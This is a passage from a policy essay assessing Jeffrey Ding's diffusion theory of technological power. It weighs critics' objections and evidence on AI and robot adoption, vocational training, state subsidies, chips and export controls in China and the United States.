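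None of these figures shows how many firms use robots, which is closer to what Ding means by diffusion. ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025) reports that 8.3 per cent of manufacturers had adopted them, while 55 per cent had none and thought the technology did not apply to their business. A country can rank eighth in the world because a few car plants own thousands of robots each. Robots are also used mostly in factories, so even a perfect measure of their use would be a poor guide to diffusion in shops, hospitals or offices.

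Seow's contribution to the roundtable helps explain why the numbers are so unstable. He asks what counts as successful uptake and "according to whose metrics", and he warns that technical systems often look more coherent from a distance than they are. For China, a trade association counts the robots and a government office counts the workers. Chinese provinces have also paid firms to install robots, and ITIF accepts that some firms may have inflated their numbers to collect subsidies, though it doubts that most did. Ding adds that some factories in China do not use their robots effectively. In his written reply, he acknowledges Seow's question but doesn't say how a state should check its own figures.

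### Politics and the long delay

Drezner's second objection is that if a GPT takes decades to raise productivity, a power transition begins long before anyone can see it, and few politicians will spend money on benefits that arrive after they leave office. He adds that even the best grand strategy is useless if another country spreads the technology faster.

Ding answers that some governments do invest for the long run. His example is the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidised chip factories and authorised programmes to train scientists and engineers. He adds that the example holds only if the act is fully implemented. That caution is reasonable, since he had complained on the podcast that the Commerce Department cared more about its next round of export controls than about the workforce.

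Ding could draw a better answer from history than the one he gives. The 1862 law behind the land-grant colleges gave states federal land to fund them, so politicians had something to show voters immediately. Congress did not have to foresee how machine tools would raise American productivity forty years later. A long delay also gives a country that has fallen behind a long time to respond, but only if it can tell that it is behind, which is difficult because diffusion is hard to measure.

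Drezner's third objection is that the theory is "devoid of politics". New technology creates winners and losers, and governments must choose between training programmes and other uses of the money, but he finds no such choices in the book. Ding first replies that nobody lobbies for diffusion policy because it helps nearly everyone a little, whereas a policy for one industry has a few large beneficiaries who will lobby for it. Atkinson had given him an example on the podcast. An early version of the CHIPS Act would have greatly expanded the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal programme that helps manufacturers adopt new methods. The final law left out the expansion, while chip plants received $49 billion.

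This explains why governments in general neglect diffusion, but not why some great powers neglect it less than others, because the beneficiaries are scattered in every country. A theory of the rise and fall of great powers has to explain that difference. Ding suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may respond better to changing demand for skills, which could account for it. But he offers this as a question for future research, so Drezner's objection remains unanswered for now.

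Ding also argues that scholars can help by telling leaders what not to do. He writes, for example, that the United States should not shut out Chinese students, because they add to its supply of AI engineers. This may be his most useful answer to Drezner, since a government could follow the advice without a forecast or waiting decades for the result.

Ding is less patient with the idea that a theory must be easy to apply. He recalls a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which Don Draper yells, "That's what the money is for!" He says his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect great powers, and that applying the theory is the job of policymakers. This is a fair defence of the historical chapters, because an explanation can be true even if it is hard to apply. It works less well for the last chapter, where he judges which country is better placed in AI and criticises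 what American officials are doing about it.

### Whether AI will keep the old lag

All of this assumes that AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. If Ding's four decades are counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the main gains would come in the 2060s. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and its own "self-replication" could drive its spread. If AI can do some of the work of adapting itself to each industry, the shortage of engineers central to Ding's theory would matter less and the gains would come sooner.

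History gives some support for a shorter lag. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that computers raised productivity faster than steam had, and that AI may be faster still. At the end of 2025, however, he found AI's contribution to productivity modest. Reorganising a company around a chatbot takes much longer than starting to use one, which a person can do in an afternoon.

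Speeding up one stage of the work may also just move the delay to the next. If AI made scientific ideas easier to produce without making experiments much quicker, for example, laboratories would mostly have more untested hypotheses. Factory owners had a similar experience when they bought electric motors but kept the old belts. Kishtainy likewise expects the full effects of AI to come only after a broad reorganisation of the economy.

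A faster spread of AI would not in itself weaken Ding's theory, since the country that adopted AI most widely could still come out ahead, only sooner. The greater threat to the theory is that AI might speed up AI research.

The gain in speed from AI would depend on how much of the work people still had to do. If AI instantly did the tasks that used to fill a quarter of a laboratory's research time, and everything else went at the old speed, the research would finish only about 1.33 times as fast. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work, the research could finish at most ten times as fast.

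Self-accelerating research would favour the first innovator because the best AI system would help build the next one. Ding expects early leads to fade, partly because no country can monopolise a field as broad as AI. But a laboratory that kept its best system for its own research could turn a small lead into a large one. If AI capabilities doubled every year, a rival six months behind would have systems about 70 per cent as capable as the leader's. If they doubled every two months, the rival's systems would be only an eighth as capable. The early window that leading-sector theorists emphasise would then matter a great deal, and American officials would have a better reason to guard frontier research than Ding allows.

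The lead would still belong to a laboratory, not yet to a whole economy. Rivals might copy the system or buy access to it, and firms at home would have to use it before national productivity rose. Kishtainy points out that much of the economy is physical, such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. A country with the best research system would still need to get capable machines into its workshops, hospitals and building sites, and its rivals could be doing the same with slightly older ones.

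## Does China's state-led model undercut the theory?

In his 2023 testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding used statistics to argue that China lags in diffusion. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into two groups: innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, and diffusion, such as the strength of links between universities and business. China's average rank was close to America's on innovation but about 20 places lower on diffusion. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares it to that of the Soviet Union, whose technological strength foreign analysts had overrated by looking mainly at its inventions.

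| Ding's indicator | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, diffusion | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank, access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | under half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities able to train AI engineers | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
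| AI papers written jointly by industry and academia | 2015–19 | under half the US number | most in the world |

The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so it has a milder diffusion deficit. Most of the data are old, but Ding still relied on the 83rd-place ranking and the university counts in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from the book.

The university count is an odd measure for this theory because it tests for research. A university qualifies if it employs one researcher who has published one paper at a leading AI conference. A college that trained thousands of competent technicians but published nothing would not count, although Ding says such technicians matter most. He admits that the measure is rough.

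Ding's evidence about firms is more convincing because he explains what holds them back. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had started using data-based predictions. Censorship and rules on where firms may store data kept small companies from using foreign cloud services, while large state-owned firms were reluctant to hand their data to outside providers. A Chinese ministry put the shortage of AI workers at 5 million.

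Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models were years rather than months behind American ones. By late 2025 he considered them roughly level, which shows how quickly China can catch up.

### What a government can order

Ding told the business magazine The Wire China that China's high-speed trains and mobile payments are special cases, though many people take them as evidence that China is better than the United States at putting technology to use. The state can build a railway by decree and absorb the losses. Payment apps cost users almost nothing and had few credit cards to displace. But a firm will move to the cloud or buy expensive industrial software only if it expects to profit. Ding said on the ITIF podcast that, for the same reason, a government cannot usefully force AI on companies that would lose money by using it.

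Ding's simplest explanation for China's lag in technology diffusion is that firms in richer countries have more to spend. But if wealth drives diffusion, America's lead in diffusion is partly a result of the economic leadership it is supposed to explain, and China's lag should shrink as the country gets richer. Ding answers that Japan was rich and still fell behind because it trained too few software engineers.

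Chinese local governments also subsidise AI adoption, an approach between ordering firms to use AI and leaving the decision to the market. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes vouchers for computing time, typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, and others that help firms buy access to existing AI models. These lower the price so that more firms find AI worth adopting. The article cites Ding's argument and presents the vouchers as a diffusion policy, which comes close to using his theory against his forecast. However, its data cover what governments offer, not how many firms use AI. A firm that gets a model almost free also has less reason to reorganise its work around it, and the article questions whether poorer cities can keep paying.

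Ding told The Wire China that leaving more decisions to provinces and cities helps diffusion, because a central ministry cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few years, but he worries that Beijing will start choosing winners. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the latest five-year plan centralises decisions about where to build data centres.

### Can an authoritarian state take a shortcut?

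Gao thinks authoritarian states may be able to spread technology through armed forces and state monopolies, without the civil institutions that Ding emphasises. He suggests that China's "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, may be a separate route to diffusion. His historical examples are weak support because he describes the diffusion in them as localised, and a new instrument can spread throughout a navy without changing how people work on land.

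In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a political economist at Harvard, explains more fully how a state-led route could work. Beijing sets a goal and local governments turn it into projects. State funds then invest in firms that apply AI, and large manufacturers become their first customers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises a 2026 working paper by Chen and Meg Rithmire, who count more than 2,000 government investment funds. Their main example is UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan to bring UBTECH into its car industry, and the company's plant there reportedly made its first robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

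Chen also explains why local officials hear few complaints about automation. Many workers in the richest cities are migrants who are not registered as residents, so the officials who promote AI have no formal political responsibility for them. This supports Drezner's complaint that Ding leaves out politics. If the people who lose from a new technology cannot easily obstruct it, an authoritarian government may have an advantage that Ding overlooks by focusing on skills.

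For contemporary evidence, Gao cites 1+X, a Chinese scheme that adds vocational certificates to ordinary qualifications. He says it trained more than 4 million technicians in AI-related skills between 2019 and 2023. He also says the book's statistical chapter shows that Chinese vocational education is particularly effective at spreading technology.

That is hard to reconcile with the book's conclusion that the United States is better placed to build AI skills. Ding said on the ITIF podcast that China spends a smaller share of its income on education than comparable countries such as Brazil, and that it has met its research targets much more reliably. He told The Wire China that the book discusses one vocational graduate, Yuan Wenkai, who became an expert in running an automated warehouse. But the book uses him to illustrate the kind of worker a country needs in large numbers, and his career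 does not show that China has enough of them.

Certificates are also poor evidence of skill. *More graduates, fewer skills*, a study of Chinese vocational education, reports that upper-secondary vocational enrolment rose from 4.56 million in 2004 to 7.11 million in 2009, yet skilled workers remained scarce. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023) blames weak curricula and teaching at every level. The same doubt applies to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's count of more than 500 Chinese universities that now offer AI-related degrees. That is far above Ding's 29, but it includes any university with a course, regardless of quality. The number that train useful AI engineers is probably somewhere between the two.

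Ding himself reports in the book that total factor productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Critics had long dismissed East Asian growth as the result of adding more workers and machines, so Kang takes the figure as a sign that China may be able to catch up with the United States.

Kang's figure covers decades when farmers moved into factories and foreign companies brought in equipment and methods, and a country can make most of those gains only once. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding puts China's productivity growth at 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.7 per cent in the decade after it. Another estimate he cites has productivity falling by 0.5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017, though he notes that growth slowed in other countries too. Kang's figure is good evidence that China could absorb established foreign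 technology quickly, which is what a poor country should do under Ding's theory, but it is much weaker evidence about AI.

### Drones and missiles

On the ITIF podcast, Atkinson raised an objection that would hold even if Ding were right about everything discussed so far. He imagined an America where AI had made insurers and rubbish collectors the most productive in the world, but which would "lose miserably" in a war because it could not make drones and missiles.

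Ding replied that he does not want governments to abandon leading sectors, and that military research will always get funding. He then described his paper with the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe on electricity in warfare. Armed forces benefited from electricity in communications, transport, coastal defences and supply, not from the electric rays that people in the late nineteenth century imagined would sweep whole battlefields. Ding expects AI to help armed forces in the same way, through many ordinary units rather than a single super-weapon.

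This is a good answer to people who expect a super-weapon, but Atkinson was asking who would make the weapons. Ding could have answered with his own American case instead. In the Second World War, American car makers produced tanks and aircraft engines with the kind of machine tools and interchangeable parts that he credits for the country's rise. That supports his view that broad industrial skill becomes military power, but it also supports Atkinson's argument, since the United States still had the factories. Ding had already conceded part of the point in his Senate testimony, where he said analysts may be right to put innovation first when they assess military power or control of supply chains.

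Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, has evidence that China now has the industries he worries about. According to its report *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, China was the largest producer in seven of ten advanced industries in 2020. The United States led only in information services, pharmaceuticals and a category of transport equipment that excludes cars. Those figures measure output, which can come from copying, but ITIF also studied innovation in Chinese firms and found that they were still behind overall but likely to match or surpass Western firms in many industries within about a decade.

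ITIF also explains why leadership in such industries can shift quickly. It imagines a company that spends $400,000 on research and equipment before production, then $10,000 to make each unit. The company earns $50,000 if it sells 100 units but loses $62,500 if it sells 75. A subsidised rival that takes a quarter of its customers therefore leaves the company with nothing to spend on its next product, and the rival pulls further ahead. An early lead in these industries can therefore grow, whereas Ding expects it to fade.

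### What would count against the theory

If China spread AI more widely than the United States and then overtook it in productivity, Ding's forecast would be wrong, but the outcome would support his theory. The theory would be in doubt if China became the economic leader by dominating a few industries while most of its firms lagged in using AI. Reviewers who cite China's success often do not say which of these outcomes they mean.

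The damaging outcome is unlikely because advanced industries are too small a share of China's economy. On ITIF's figures, China produced roughly $2.6 trillion of the world's $10.1 trillion of advanced-industry output in 2020. That was about a sixth of the Chinese economy. If every worker in those industries had become twice as productive, China's total output would have risen by only about a sixth, far too little to match American output per person. To lead in productivity, China also has to improve its farms, shops, hospitals and offices.

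ITIF predicts that China will succeed at diffusion. It expects Chinese productivity to keep rising faster than American productivity, probably until it reaches about 80 per cent of the US level, almost entirely because industries serving the home market will use more technology. With China's population, that would produce an economy two or three times the size of America's. ITIF worries less about this diffusion than about Chinese innovation, whereas for Ding the diffusion would be the more important change.

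Atkinson's objection is therefore strongest against the last link in Ding's argument, from productivity to power. China might be able to cut off the parts that American weapons need even if it never matches American productivity. That is compatible with a theory of economic leadership, but Ding also has to account for it because his book is about the rise of great powers.

If subsidies and pressure from officials spread AI through China without a large supply of trained engineers, Ding would still be right that diffusion matters but wrong about what causes it.

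### AI Plus and the adoption figures

China's State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025, calling for the adoption rate of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Chen, eight ministries issued a manufacturing plan in December with detailed targets for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that China would begin carrying out AI Plus in 2026.

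The results so far mostly measure the supply of AI. By early 2026, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, regulators had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked organisations. A registered service may have few customers, and Chen and Rithmire find that AI use is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. These figures don't show whether a small firm in a remote province such as Qinghai uses the technology, which is Ding's usual test.

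Surveys differ on whether AI use is more common in China or the United States. Richard Gray and Michael Gary compare three in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, although slightly more American organisations had fully implemented it. McKinsey's figures from March 2025 were 56 per cent for Greater China and 57 per cent for North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 per cent in the United States. By that estimate, China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million.

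The gap between 83 and 15 per cent is partly due to what each survey counted. An organisation can say it uses AI if one department has tried a chatbot, and Microsoft counted people, not firms. The SAS result may show that Chinese managers are keener to experiment, or only that they are keener to say they do. Ding told the Swiss bank UBS in June 2026 that he would disregard such surveys because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers data on job advertisements and on how much text AI models process for paying organisations. This is sensible, but he should be equally cautious about his own older figures on small Chinese firms.

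Chinese models used abroad complicate the comparison further. Osaji argues that China seeks dominance by making its models cheap and free to download so that people worldwide adopt them, whereas Ding's theory concerns adoption at home. Airbnb, according to Gray and Gary, uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service. Osaji would count that as a Chinese success, but in Ding's terms a Chinese invention is raising American productivity. Exporting a technology may bring China influence and revenue, which are closer to the benefits that leading-sector theorists emphasize.

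### Chips and weak demand

China's shortage of advanced chips, usually discussed as a limit on training new models, may also limit diffusion, because every firm that uses a model needs computing power to run it. In 2023 Ding told the Senate that he and a colleague had found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese chips. Chen says that Chinese suppliers have since raised their share of the country's AI chip market from under 10 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, and that DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. A larger share does not necessarily mean that China has enough chips, because American export controls also reduced the supply from abroad.

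This weakens Ding's argument against export controls. He criticises them as an attempt to monopolise innovation, which he thinks cannot work for long. But if a lack of chips also keeps Chinese firms from using AI, the controls slow diffusion, and American officials have a reason, by his own theory, to keep them. Chen would reply that the controls gave China a "sense of urgency" to build its own supply, so their effect may not last.

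Money may be a bigger obstacle than chips. Ding told UBS that Chinese AI companies invest far less than American ones, perhaps mainly because Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for language models. Guo and Xu (2026) go further in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, arguing from similar evidence that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices prevent China from leading such a revolution. State subsidies may add to the problem. Gray and Gary report that profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 as firms competed for subsidies, and firms with thin profits have little to spend on software.

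Ding has become more critical of the United States but has not changed his forecast. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a "diffusion marathon" with the sprint to artificial general intelligence that many American officials imagine. In an interview for the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that the Trump administration had hurt America's ability to spread AI much more than it had helped. He told UBS that restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education worried him most. Even so, he said it would be "very surprising" if China came out ahead, because the United States has much more room for mistakes.

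Ding's confidence still depends heavily on America's lead in cloud computing and digital records. That lead is real, but he has not said how far it would have to shrink before he changed his mind. Without such a threshold, he could attribute a Chinese lead in AI adoption to American mistakes and keep his view of China's system.
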